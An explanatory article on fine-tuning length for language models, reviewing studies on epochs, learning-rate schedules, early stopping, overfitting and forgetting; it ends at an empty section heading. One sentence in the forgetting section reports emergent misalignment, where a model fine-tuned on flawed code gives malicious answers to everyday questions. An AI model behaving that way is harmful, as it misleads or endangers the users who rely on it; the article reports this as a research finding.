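# How long to fine-tune a pretrained language model: diminishing returns, overfitting and early stopping

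## Fine-tuning, overfitting and early stopping explained

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers usually build one in two stages. During pretraining, they start from random weights and train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of general text. During fine-tuning, they train the pretrained model further on a much smaller dataset, such as customer-support replies or worked solutions to mathematics problems, chosen for a particular task or behaviour. This is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the examples are responses that the model should learn to reproduce token by token. Many fine-tuning datasets hold only a few thousand examples, so another pass through them takes little compute, and developers have to decide how many passes to make.

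Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, describe a widely adopted practice of fine-tuning for two to five epochs, where an epoch is one full pass over the fine-tuning data. The reason they give is that longer training "yields diminishing returns and may even increase the risk of overfitting". A model overfits when it fits the training data better but does worse on data held out from training. Sun and Raskutti take this practice as given and offer a theory of why so few epochs are enough. Whether they are enough depends a good deal on what one measures and how large the dataset is.

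### Loss, updates and epochs

Training needs a number to push down, and for language models that number is almost always the cross-entropy loss. For a classifier with $N$ examples, where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its correct label, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

With the natural logarithm, the loss is 0 when the correct label has probability 1, 0.69 when it has probability 0.5, and 6.9 when it has probability 0.001. The loss has no upper limit.

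For supervised fine-tuning the same idea applies to each token of the response. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write it as

$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \log p(y_{ij} \mid x_i, y_{i,<j}),$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th token of the $i$-th reference response, $y_{i,<j}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $M$ is the total number of response tokens. Note that the model predicts each token from the reference text so far and never from its own earlier output. The loss thus measures how probable the model makes one particular written answer. It does not measure whether the model, left to write by itself, would reach a correct one. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is $e^L$ and ranks models in the same order. Others report token accuracy, the share of response tokens that the model ranks first.

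The training program computes the loss $L$ on a small batch of examples, then computes the gradient $\nabla L$ (the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Each such move is called an update. The simplest update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where $\theta$ is the weights and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size.

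Epochs and updates are easy to confuse. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained on datasets of 5,000 examples each. One epoch over such a dataset takes 625 updates with a batch size of 8, but 313 with a batch size of 16. Two teams can therefore both report "three epochs" after updating the weights a very different number of times.

Fine-tuning runs may also differ in which weights they change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the pretrained weights and adds a small trainable correction to each chosen weight matrix $W$, giving $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension $r$ is the rank, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, LoRA at rank 64 trains only about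 524,000 weights, or about 3% as many.

Across nine models of up to 32 billion weights, O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in held-out loss. LoRA's best learning rate was about $10^{-3}$, compared with roughly $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning. A learning rate that is low for LoRA can be too high for full fine-tuning, so an epoch count is hard to interpret without knowing the method and learning rate.

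### Learning-rate schedules and unfinished checkpoints

Few training runs hold the learning rate fixed. Most raise it over a short warmup and then lower it according to a schedule. A popular choice is cosine decay, which *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) gives as

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

with $t$ the current update and $T$ the planned length of the run. The length is part of the formula, so a developer has to choose it before training starts.

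Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during a run, can mislead anyone who uses them to study training length. Suppose an eight-epoch run uses a cosine schedule that decays the learning rate to zero, with no warmup. After two epochs, its learning rate is still 85% of the peak, while a run planned for two epochs would have reached zero. Both models have trained on the same examples the same number of times, but only the two-epoch model has completed its learning rate decay.

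Why should slowing down matter? Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the true gradient. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) uses a simple model of training near the best weights. If $d_t$ is the gap between the current weights and the best ones, the next update turns it into roughly

$$d_{t+1} \approx d_t - \eta H d_t + \eta \xi_t.$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and $\xi_t$ is the noise from the batch. A large $\eta$ moves the weights toward the target faster, but it also multiplies the noise, so they keep jittering around the target. Lowering $\eta$ late in the run lets them settle. If this account is right, decay should matter less when the batches are huge and the noise is small. Consistent with this, in experiments with 4,096 sequences in a batch, using a constant rate and averaging recent weights generally did better than cosine decay on all but the shortest runs.

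The effect on pretraining is well documented. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, trained models on cosine schedules of several lengths and compared them at the same update counts. At each count, the model whose schedule ended there did better than models partway through longer schedules. A remedy is to hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only in a short final phase, which can start from any saved checkpoint. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach. Whenever the team wanted a finished model, they branched off a copy, decayed its learning rate to zero, and continued the main run.

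The evidence for fine-tuning is thinner and less consistent. In one-epoch LoRA runs at the well-tuned rate of $10^{-3}$, O'Neill and colleagues found that cosine decay beat a constant rate in all six comparisons. At a tenth of that rate, the constant schedule won all six, presumably because the decayed runs had moved too little. They also trained a single model for eight epochs at a constant rate. It ended with nearly the same held-out loss as its decayed counterpart (0.13 against 0.14), but it scored only 0.15 on a test of general instruction-following, compared with 0.39 for the decayed run. This is only one run, but it suggests that an unfinished schedule can distort side effects as well as loss. The clean way to compare two epochs with eight is to train separate runs, each with its own complete schedule, as O'Neill and colleagues did in their main epoch experiment.

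### Early stopping as an algorithm

Early stopping replaces a fixed number of epochs with a rule. In its common form it runs as follows.

1. Divide the data into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. Train on the training set. At regular intervals, often once per epoch, save a checkpoint and compute a chosen measure on the validation set.
3. If the result is the best so far, mark that checkpoint and set a counter to zero. Otherwise add one to the counter.
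4. Stop when the counter reaches a preset number, the patience, or when the run reaches its maximum length.
5. Keep the marked checkpoint and score it on the test set.

Suppose the developer tracks validation loss (the average cross-entropy on the validation set) and sets the patience to two epochs. If the losses after successive epochs are 0.60, 0.45, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.47, training stops after epoch five and the developer keeps the checkpoint from epoch three. The developer would miss any later improvement, such as a drop to 0.40 in epoch six. Formally, let $\ell_t$ be the validation loss after epoch $t$ and $P$ the patience. Training stops at the first epoch $t$ where none of $\ell_{t-P+1}, \dots, \ell_t$ is lower than $\ell_{t-P}$.

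That last possibility separates early stopping from a similar method, finishing the whole run and picking the best checkpoint afterwards. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared the two on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. Among all the checkpoints of a finished run, selecting by the measure they cared about, such as accuracy, often worked as well as selecting by validation loss, or better. When the same measure also decided when to stop, the results could be noticeably worse, probably because accuracy moves in jumps and can stay flat for many epochs, so the patience runs out while the loss is still slowly falling. Their networks were small classifiers and image models, so the detailed results may not carry over to language models.

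Early stopping is also hard to combine with a decaying schedule, since it interrupts the run before the learning rate has come down. Stollenwerk (2022), in *Adaptive Fine-Tuning of Transformer-Based Language Models for Named Entity Recognition*, addressed this by tying the schedule to the validation loss. The rate stays constant after warmup until the loss rises, then falls linearly to zero over seven epochs. Training ends there unless a new best loss appears, in which case the constant rate resumes.

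Choosing a checkpoint also carries a statistical risk. With ten or thirty candidates and a few hundred validation items, the best score may be due to luck. Chang and colleagues measured this on 75 fine-tuning runs, most of them on mathematics problems. They chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half of the evaluation items. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave a score 0.76 points below that of the final checkpoint. The learning rate decayed linearly to the end of each run, so only the final checkpoint had completed the schedule, which may account for some of its advantage.

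### Four meanings of "generalisation loss"

The rule above works with any measure the developer chooses, and warnings that long fine-tuning harms generalisation refer to at least four different measures.

The warning may be about validation loss, which rises when the model gives lower probability to the correct outputs of held-out examples. It may instead be about the task score on similar data, such as the share of new problems from the same source that the model solves. Most users who say a fine-tuned model has gotten worse would mean that this score has fallen.

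Fine-tuning can also cause forgetting, the loss of abilities or knowledge that the pretrained model had. Detecting it requires tests unrelated to the fine-tuning task. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, scored each fine-tuned model on the three tasks it had not trained on. After the longest training, its scores on those tasks were on average 0.05 to 0.44 lower than the original model's. Finally, fine-tuning can produce unwanted behaviour on unrelated inputs. A model trained on computer code with hidden security flaws may start giving malicious answers to everyday questions, although nothing in the fine-tuning data concerned such questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and a validation set of more code or a standard test of ability may not reveal it.

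The boundaries between these kinds of harm are not perfectly sharp, because "similar data" is a matter of degree. But evidence for one kind is not evidence for another, and a stopping rule based on validation loss directly protects against only one of them.

### How loss and accuracy can part

Validation loss can rise while the task score improves. To see how, we can score a model at an early and a later checkpoint on ten held-out questions with two possible answers each.

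| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 8, each at probability 0.8 | 9, each at probability 0.99 |
| Wrong answers | 2, with 0.3 on the true answer | 1, with 0.001 on the true answer |
| Sum of losses | 8 × 0.223 + 2 × 1.204 = 4.19 | 9 × 0.010 + 1 × 6.908 = 7.00 |
| Average loss | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% |

The loss has risen by two thirds, but the model answers one more question correctly. One item accounts for 6.91 of the later total loss of 7.00. If the eight right answers stayed right and one of the two wrong answers became right, nine of the ten items have a lower loss than before. Early stopping would keep the earlier checkpoint if it monitored validation loss and the later one if it monitored accuracy.

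The early model gives its chosen answers an average probability of 0.78 and is right 80% of the time, so its probabilities roughly match its accuracy. The later model is right more often, 90% of the time, but it is overconfident, with an average probability of 0.99. It is the better choice for someone who only needs the answers, while someone who has to act on the probabilities has good reason to prefer the early model.

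Loss and accuracy can also diverge on generated text because a mathematics problem may have many valid solutions, while the loss scores only the one in the reference. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and compared its checkpoints from epochs three and ten. On held-out grade-school problems, the perplexity of the reference solutions was about four and a half times as high at epoch ten as at epoch three. Accuracy, which would also have worsened in classical overfitting, rose from 75.6% to 76.4%.

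Their most dramatic figures come from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where perplexity rose from 4.5 at epoch two to 40.5 at epoch ten while accuracy went from 21.6% to 25.0%. These figures deserve less weight because GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Accuracy that starts at the level of guessing can't show whether further training damaged the model's ability to answer the questions.

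A steady score on similar data also does not show that the rise in perplexity was harmless. On six mathematics tests less like the training data, the average score reported by Ruan and colleagues fell from 60.2% to 58.1%, and one test accounted for nearly half of the fall.

### What the two-to-five-epoch claim rests on

For their statement about diminishing returns and overfitting, Sun and Raskutti cite only Stollenwerk's paper on an adaptive method. Stollenwerk makes a rather different point, that the right number of epochs depends on the size of the dataset, and notes that researchers had achieved state-of-the-art results with anywhere from 3 to 20 epochs.

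Its own runs on CoNLL-2003, a standard English dataset for finding names in text, lasted about 11 epochs on average with all the data and about 49 with the smallest sample, half a percent of the data. These counts include the last seven epochs, when the learning rate was falling. Validation loss must therefore have stopped improving around the fourth epoch on the full dataset, which fits the convention, and after the fortieth on the smallest sample.

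The difference is less surprising when training is measured in updates. The full training set has about 14,000 sentences, so three epochs with a batch size of 16 take about 2,600 updates. Half a percent of the training set is about 70 sentences, so three epochs take only 15 updates.

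## Experiments on BERT classifiers: testing the three-epoch habit

### The original advice

The habit of fine-tuning for about three epochs goes back to BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words in a passage rather than writing text from left to right. To turn BERT into a classifier, a developer adds a small layer of random weights to convert BERT's summary of the input into a score for each label, then trains the whole network on labelled examples. Much of the early research on fine-tuning length used such classifiers.

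Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) wrote in *BERT* that the best settings differ from task to task, but that a small range had worked well on all of theirs: 2, 3 or 4 epochs, a batch size of 16 or 32, and a learning rate of 2, 3 or 5 × 10⁻⁵. They suggested trying all 18 combinations and keeping the model that did best on held-out data. This advice doesn't show that a fifth epoch does harm.

In their own main experiments on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, they used three epochs for every dataset, from 392,000 examples down to 2,500, and searched only over the learning rate. They found that datasets of more than 100,000 examples were far less sensitive to the fine-tuning settings than small ones. The larger version of BERT, with 340 million weights, was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran the fine-tuning several times with different random choices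 and kept the best model.

### 2,100 runs of three epochs

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, kept the three epochs and measured how much the results depended on chance. They fine-tuned the larger BERT on four GLUE tasks: MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and SST (whether a sentence from a film review is positive). They varied only the new layer's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Combining 25 versions of each gave 625 runs on each of the three small datasets, and combining 15 versions of each gave 225 runs on SST, which has 67,000 examples.

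Accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points across runs on RTE, which has 2,500 examples, and 0.28 points on SST. Some runs on the small datasets scored little better or worse than a classifier that always gives the most common label, while others did very well. The best RTE run reached 77.3%, compared with about 70% reported for the same model in earlier papers. The spread between runs is real, but the 77.3% is inflated because it is the best of more than 18,000 evaluations on the same 277 questions.

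The paper's subtitle promises "early stopping", which is easy to misread. Dodge and colleagues start $t$ runs, pause them all after a fraction $f$ of the planned training, and finish only the $p$ most promising. Measured in full runs, the cost is

$$tf + p(1-f).$$

On MRPC, for example, the best use of a budget of 20 full runs was to start 41, pause them at 30% of training, and finish 11 (41 × 0.3 + 11 × 0.7 = 20). This saves compute, and it works because runs that do badly early tend to finish badly. It doesn't stop runs before they overfit, since every run that is kept completes its three epochs. These experiments also couldn't have shown whether a fourth or a tenth epoch would help.

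### Failed runs had not learned the task

Two common explanations for the failures at the time were that fine-tuning on small datasets is inherently unstable and that the model forgets what it learned in pretraining. Either would be a reason to keep fine-tuning short. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* and rejected them.

They counted a run as failed if its final accuracy was no better than always predicting the most common label. On RTE, which has two labels, the training loss of the failed runs stayed at about 0.69, no better than guessing, so overfitting was not the cause of these failures.

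Forgetting did occur, but it looked more like a symptom of failed training than its cause. When Mosbach and colleagues restored the pretrained weights in roughly the top 10 of 24 layers, the failed models largely recovered their ability to fill in missing words. The successful models had also changed in these layers, but less. In failed runs, the gradients were of a reasonable size near the output but almost vanished in the lower layers, so training kept changing the top layers and barely changed the rest.

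Much of the trouble came from a small omission in the software. BERT's developers used a version of Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update by running averages of past gradients. For a gradient $g_t$ at update $t$, Adam keeps

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2,$$

and moves the weight by the learning rate times $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. Both averages start at zero, so at first they are too small. With the usual values $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v_t$ takes much longer to catch up than $m_t$, and dividing by a number that is too small makes the updates too large. Standard Adam corrects for this by multiplying the learning rate by

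$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}.$$

The BERT version left this factor out. By the formula, this makes the first update about 3.2 times as large as it should be, the tenth about 6.5 times and the hundredth still 3.2 times. Three epochs on RTE with a batch size of 32 take only 237 updates, and the last is still 2.2 times the correct size, so the whole run uses oversized steps. On MNLI, the GLUE dataset with 392,000 examples, three epochs take 36,750 updates, and the error mostly wears off after the first couple of thousand. This explains much of why large datasets seemed so much easier to train on.

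Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, independently found the same omission. They ran 50 random seeds on each of four small datasets, with and without the correction. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, which is close to guessing. Restoring the correction sharply reduced the variation between runs and lowered the average training loss on all four datasets.

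### Why small datasets get too few updates

Even with a correct optimiser, three epochs can be very little training. With a batch size of 32, a dataset of 1,000 examples gives 32 updates per epoch (including a partial last batch), so three epochs make 96 updates. Reaching 3,000 updates would take about a quarter of an epoch on MNLI, 38 epochs on RTE and 94 epochs on the 1,000 examples.

A rough calculation suggests that 96 updates leave the model little room to adapt. The usual schedule raises the learning rate from zero to a peak of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and brings it back to zero, for an average of 10⁻⁵. If a weight's gradient keeps pointing the same way, Adam with bias correction moves that weight by about the learning rate at each update, or about 0.001 over 96 updates. That is about a twentieth of the typical initial size of the random weights in the new top layer, which is 0.02. The model can still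 learn, because small shifts in millions of weights add up. For the longer training run on MNLI, the same calculation gives 0.37.

Mosbach and colleagues separated the effect of the number of examples from that of the number of updates. They cut three datasets down to 1,000 examples each and trained with 25 seeds, both for three epochs and for as many updates as three epochs on the full dataset would take. The three-epoch runs failed much more often than runs on the full data. With the larger number of updates, no runs failed on two of the datasets and one failed on the third.

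This took about 11 epochs for MRPC, 26 for CoLA and 314 for QNLI, far more than the conventional three. In QNLI, which has about 105,000 examples, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Repeating examples made up for the missing updates, but the models trained on 1,000 examples still scored lower than those trained on the full datasets because they had less data to learn from.

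### Longer training on small datasets

For small datasets, Mosbach and colleagues recommended restoring the correction, keeping the learning rate low and training for 20 epochs, until the training loss is almost zero. Over 25 seeds, mean accuracy on RTE rose from 50.9% with the standard recipe to 67.3%. On CoLA, which is scored by the correlation between predicted and true labels (0 for guessing, 100 for perfect), the mean rose from 45.6 to 62.1 and the standard deviation fell from 25.6 to 1.8.

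Most of the gain on CoLA came from eliminating bad runs; the best run improved only from 64.6 to 65.3. The comparison also changes both the optimiser and the number of epochs, so it can't separate their effects. But the experiments do provide direct evidence about overfitting. Across 450 models fine-tuned on RTE with various settings, accuracy on held-out examples did not fall even when the training loss was as low as 10⁻⁵. This result doesn't show whether the models' probabilities were getting worse.

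The study by Zhang and colleagues isolates the effect of length better, because both arms used corrected Adam. They tried up to 3,200 updates, chose the best number on validation data, and then ran 20 new fine-tunings and scored them on separate test data. These are the mean test scores:

| Task | Full data, 3 epochs | Full data, longer | 1,000 examples, 3 epochs | 1,000 examples, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
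| RTE | 69.5 | 72.3 | 62.5 | 65.2 |
| MRPC | 90.8 | 90.5 | 80.5 | 83.8 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 89.0 | 89.6 | 84.7 | 88.0 |
| CoLA | 63.0 | 62.4 | 45.9 | 48.8 |
| SST | – | – | 89.7 | 90.9 |
| QNLI | – | – | 78.6 | 81.4 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | – | – | 74.0 | 77.4 |
| MNLI | – | – | 52.2 | 67.5 |

With 1,000 examples, longer training helped on all eight tasks, usually by about three points and on MNLI by fifteen. With the full small datasets, which have 2,500 to 8,600 examples, two scores rose and two fell slightly. The 2.8-point gain on RTE is weak evidence, because the test set had only 139 questions and the gain amounts to about four more correct answers.

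These results also provide only limited evidence about whether training longer can make a model worse, because Zhang and colleagues evaluated each run ten times and kept the best checkpoint. If a model deteriorated late in a run, they could still use an earlier copy. Their results establish that longer runs contain better models. The evidence that the last checkpoint is safe too comes from the RTE experiment by Mosbach and colleagues, who scored models at the end of training.

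How long a model needs to train also depends on its starting weights. Zhang and colleagues replaced up to six of BERT's top layers with random weights before fine-tuning, because they thought those layers were too specialised in filling in missing words. On the 1,000-example version of MNLI, this raised the three-epoch score from 52.2 to 66.4, almost as high as the intact model scored after long training. The extra epochs had therefore helped partly by correcting unhelpful starting weights.

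They also retested methods that other researchers had introduced to stabilise fine-tuning by keeping the weights close to their pretrained values. Once Adam was corrected, penalising distance from the pretrained weights brought no noticeable benefit. These methods had probably been compensating for the faulty optimiser, so their earlier success is weak evidence that BERT needed protection from too much training.

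### The study behind the diminishing-returns claim

Stollenwerk, whom Sun and Raskutti cite for diminishing returns and a risk of overfitting, compared the adaptive method with two baselines, the 20-epoch recipe and a five-epoch version of it. The adaptive method uses the validation loss to determine when to wind down training. The table gives the results on CoNLL-2003, an English name-finding dataset, for different shares of the training data. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of true names that it finds).

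| Share of training data | 5 epochs | 20 epochs | Adaptive | Epochs used by adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | all runs failed | 0.327 | 0.611 | 49 |
| 2% | 0.338 | 0.827 | 0.839 | 23 |
| 10% | 0.880 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 15 |
| 100% | 0.918 | 0.920 | 0.921 | 11 |

The last row supports half of the claim. Returns diminished on the full dataset, where going from five epochs to twenty added only 0.002. The first two rows contradict the claim for small datasets, where five epochs were far too few. The adaptive method trained for 191 epochs on a Spanish medical dataset cut down to 0.5% of its size.

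Stollenwerk also fitted a curve to the scores,

$$F_1 = a_0 - \frac{a_1}{Nx} - \frac{a_2}{(Nx)^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of epochs, $x$ is the share of the data and the $a$'s are constants. At a fixed batch size, $Nx$ is proportional to the number of updates, so the formula treats twenty epochs on a tenth of the data and five epochs on four tenths as equivalent. They are not quite. On CoNLL-2003 the first combination scored 0.894 and the second 0.910. The number of updates accounts for most of the variation in the scores, but fresh examples are still worth more than repeated ones.

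The paper offers little support for the other half of the claim, that longer training risks overfitting. With a smaller model on the full English data, validation loss was lowest at around epoch three. It finished at 0.041 after five epochs and 0.063 after twenty, so by that measure the model did overfit. But F1 improved with further training, from 0.898 when training stopped at epoch four, as soon as the loss rose, to 0.906 after seven more epochs with a falling learning rate.

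Stollenwerk concludes that the model benefits from training beyond the loss minimum. But in another of the paper's experiments, seven more epochs at a constant learning rate gave a score of only 0.896, so the benefit in that case seems to have come from letting the learning rate fall rather than from the extra epochs. On a Swedish dataset, though, the extra epochs raised the score from 0.866 to 0.872 with either schedule.

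Stollenwerk also tested longer training, almost by accident, by shrinking the validation set to 1% of its size. The validation loss became too noisy to stop training promptly. On one Swedish dataset, the runs lasted about 30 epochs instead of 12, and F1 was 0.811 instead of 0.807. With 80% of the training data, a similar overrun lowered F1 from 0.807 to 0.797, though the scores also varied more from run to run. In a footnote, Stollenwerk warns that overfitting must eventually lower F1, but cites only Mosbach and colleagues, who found no such decline on RTE and recommended training for longer than the conventional two to five epochs on small datasets.

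### A recent Turkish example

*StutterStigma-TR* (Dölek and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) shows the same split between loss and classification score over 20 epochs. The study trained a Turkish version of BERT, with some added components, to classify social media posts about stuttering as stigmatising, neutral or supportive. Each run used 4,333 posts for training and 482 for validation. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which counts rare classes as much as common ones.

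Averaged over three seeds, validation loss was lowest at epoch 4, while macro-F1 was highest at epoch 15. In a two-class version of the task, these were epochs 4 and 11. Dölek and Sadeghzadeh attribute the rising loss to growing overconfidence, and they selected checkpoints by macro-F1.

After the early epochs the macro-F1 curve is nearly flat, and with 482 posts, differences of a point or so are within the noise, so the results don't show that this task needs 15 epochs. The checkpoints also differ in learning rate. The rate warms up for the first 20% of training, which is exactly four epochs, so it is at its peak at the epoch-4 checkpoint, which has the lowest loss. By epoch 15 it has fallen to about 31% of that peak. A separate four-epoch run with its own complete schedule might have scored better than the epoch-4 checkpoint, but the study does not include one.

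One comparison used two sets of settings for regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. With the first set, validation loss was lowest at epoch 1.4 on average and then rose by 2.06 by epoch 20. With the second, the minimum came at epoch 3.4 and the rise was only 0.30. Yet the best checkpoints classified posts about equally well, with macro-F1 of 75.9% and 75.8%. For someone who needs only the labels, the size of the rise in loss is therefore a poor guide to how much damage long training has done.

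### From classifiers to models that write

Some of these findings also apply to large generative models. With any network, a smaller dataset gives fewer updates per epoch at the same batch size, so three epochs will undertrain a model if the dataset is small enough. A bad result after a short run may also come from too little training or a faulty optimiser rather than overfitting. The training loss is an easy way to check, since a model that overfits has a low training loss.

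The specific epoch counts do not carry over to generative models. A BERT classifier has to train a layer of random weights from scratch, whereas a generative model can usually be fine-tuned with its existing output layer. A classifier also gets only 1,000 predictions to learn from in 1,000 labelled examples. A generative model gets half a million from 1,000 responses of 500 tokens each, although neighbouring tokens are far from independent. And the failures of 2020 were due in good part to an omission that at least one major software library had already fixed by default in July 2019.

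The bigger gap is in what the experiments measured. A classifier only has to choose the right label, and it can become overconfident without changing its choice. A model that generates text samples each token from its probabilities and continues from what it has written, so distorted probabilities can affect the text itself. Forgetting also matters more in a general-purpose assistant. Mosbach and colleagues saw no clear reason why a fine-tuned BERT should still be able to fill in missing words, and a grammar checker has no need to. But users expect an assistant to keep its other abilities after fine-tuning, and a GLUE score would not show whether it had lost them.

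## Epoch sweeps on text-generating models: when loss and quality disagree

### Two early observations

Validation loss can be a poor guide to how well a model writes. An early example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the team first fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on example responses to about 13,000 prompts. Validation loss got worse after one epoch, but further epochs improved human ratings of the responses and the scores of a reward model, a second network that predicts which response people would prefer. The team therefore chose the final checkpoint by reward model score.

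Repeated data did lower the accuracy of the reward model, which compares responses, even though the model that wrote them kept getting better. To train the reward model, people ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives up to 36 pairs to compare. Each response appears in up to eight of those pairs, so when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass was enough to cause overfitting. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together solved the problem and improved both validation accuracy and loss.

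A year later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights for 15 epochs on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They found that perplexity did not correlate with response quality, so they selected checkpoints by hand, between epochs 5 and 10, using 50 held-out prompts. At their batch size of 32, this was only about 160 to 320 updates, so the runs were short despite the many epochs.

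*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 4,000 examples for 15 epochs. After each epoch, they had it answer 100 held-out instructions and measured how often its answers won a comparison. The checkpoint with the highest win rate came from epoch 11. It won 29.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of this kind, while a different checkpoint won only 16.5%.

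All three teams compared checkpoints from within a single run, so the earlier checkpoints were saved before the learning-rate schedule had finished. In the LIMA run, for example, the learning rate was still at 70% of its starting value after epoch 5.

### A controlled comparison of one to eight epochs

O'Neill and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate models for 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs, each with its own complete learning-rate warmup and decay. The tasks came from customers' production systems, with 5,000 examples per task. They trained two models with about 8 billion weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and also included a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights.

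| Task | Average response length (Qwen3 tokens) | What the task score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 167 | How often responses follow the instructions |
| Leasing | 219 | How often responses avoid critical errors |
| Security | 998 | How well the reported findings match the reference (F1) |
| Docs | 3,019 | Quality of markup and writing |

A stronger language model, GPT-5.5, graded the responses under rules that the customers had helped write. The team also checked general ability with IFEval, whose prompts contain instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count. The score is the share of prompts on which the model follows every instruction.

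In every combination of model, method and task, validation loss reached its minimum by about the second epoch and then rose until the eighth. On the harder tasks it ended 40% to 120% above its minimum, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model overfitted even more. The exact turning point is uncertain because there were no three-epoch runs.

The task scores did not get worse along with the loss. After eight epochs, they averaged 0.32 to 0.66 higher than the original model's on docs, support and security, and were barely higher on leasing, where the original model already did well. A developer who stopped at the lowest validation loss would have trained for about two epochs, although the grader rated the eight-epoch models as good or better.

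It is less clear whether the extra six epochs improved the task scores. O'Neill and colleagues write in presenting the sweep that the judged score "holds or rises" through eight epochs, but in their introduction and conclusion they say that it does not improve past about two. Both descriptions would fit a score that stayed level in most combinations and rose in a few. The extra training seems to have done no visible harm to the task and probably brought little benefit.

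Scores may also hold up unusually well on these datasets because every training response had already met the standard that the grader later applied to the fine-tuned models. A model drafted each response, the task's own evaluator graded it and explained what was wrong, and the model revised it until it passed. Copying such responses more and more closely is unlikely to lower the score. Eight epochs might look worse with ordinary data, in which some responses are wrong or badly written. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their grader is not independent of the training data, which is why they also used IFEval.

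### The cost in general instruction-following

In about half of the combinations, IFEval scores fell as the number of epochs grew. With full fine-tuning on the support task, Qwen3-8B scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. For tasks that mostly involve extracting information, scores were already low and stayed flat. Scores fell by similar amounts with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

In O'Neill and colleagues' support example, most of the damage came after the second epoch. The untuned model scored 0.78, and the score fell by about 0.05 over the first two epochs and by 0.39 over the next six. This does not fit their conclusion that most of the damage comes from fine-tuning at all and that extra epochs only deepen it.

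Some of the damage may come from a high learning rate rather than repetition. In the comparison described earlier, which used Qwen3-8B on this same support task, the single run with a constant learning rate lost more of its general instruction-following than the run with a decayed rate, and it had a lower task score. Decay didn't prevent all of the damage, though, since the decayed run still ended with only half of the original IFEval score.

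A company that will always give its support model the same instructions may not care about a fall in IFEval score from 0.73 to 0.34. If the instructions may change after the model is in use, the fall is serious, and its size would not have been clear from the task score or the validation loss.

### Where validation loss does predict quality

Validation loss is still of some use for these models. O'Neill and colleagues also graded 224 one-epoch runs of the two 8-billion-weight models, using various learning rates and batch sizes. For a given model, task and method, runs with lower validation loss tended to have higher task scores. The rank correlation between loss and score, which would be −1 if the two orderings were exactly opposite, ranged from −0.38 for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B to −0.88 for LoRA on the same model.

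The relationship was weaker across model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the tasks but received lower scores from the grader.

Loss may rank learning rates better than epoch counts because the one-epoch models had seen each example only once, so differences in their loss mostly reflect how well they had learned the task. A model that sees the same responses again can also become more confident in their exact wording, which raises the loss on new responses without necessarily making the model's own responses worse. If this is right, a developer can safely use validation loss to choose a learning rate but can be misled by it when choosing the number of epochs.

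### More examples or more passes

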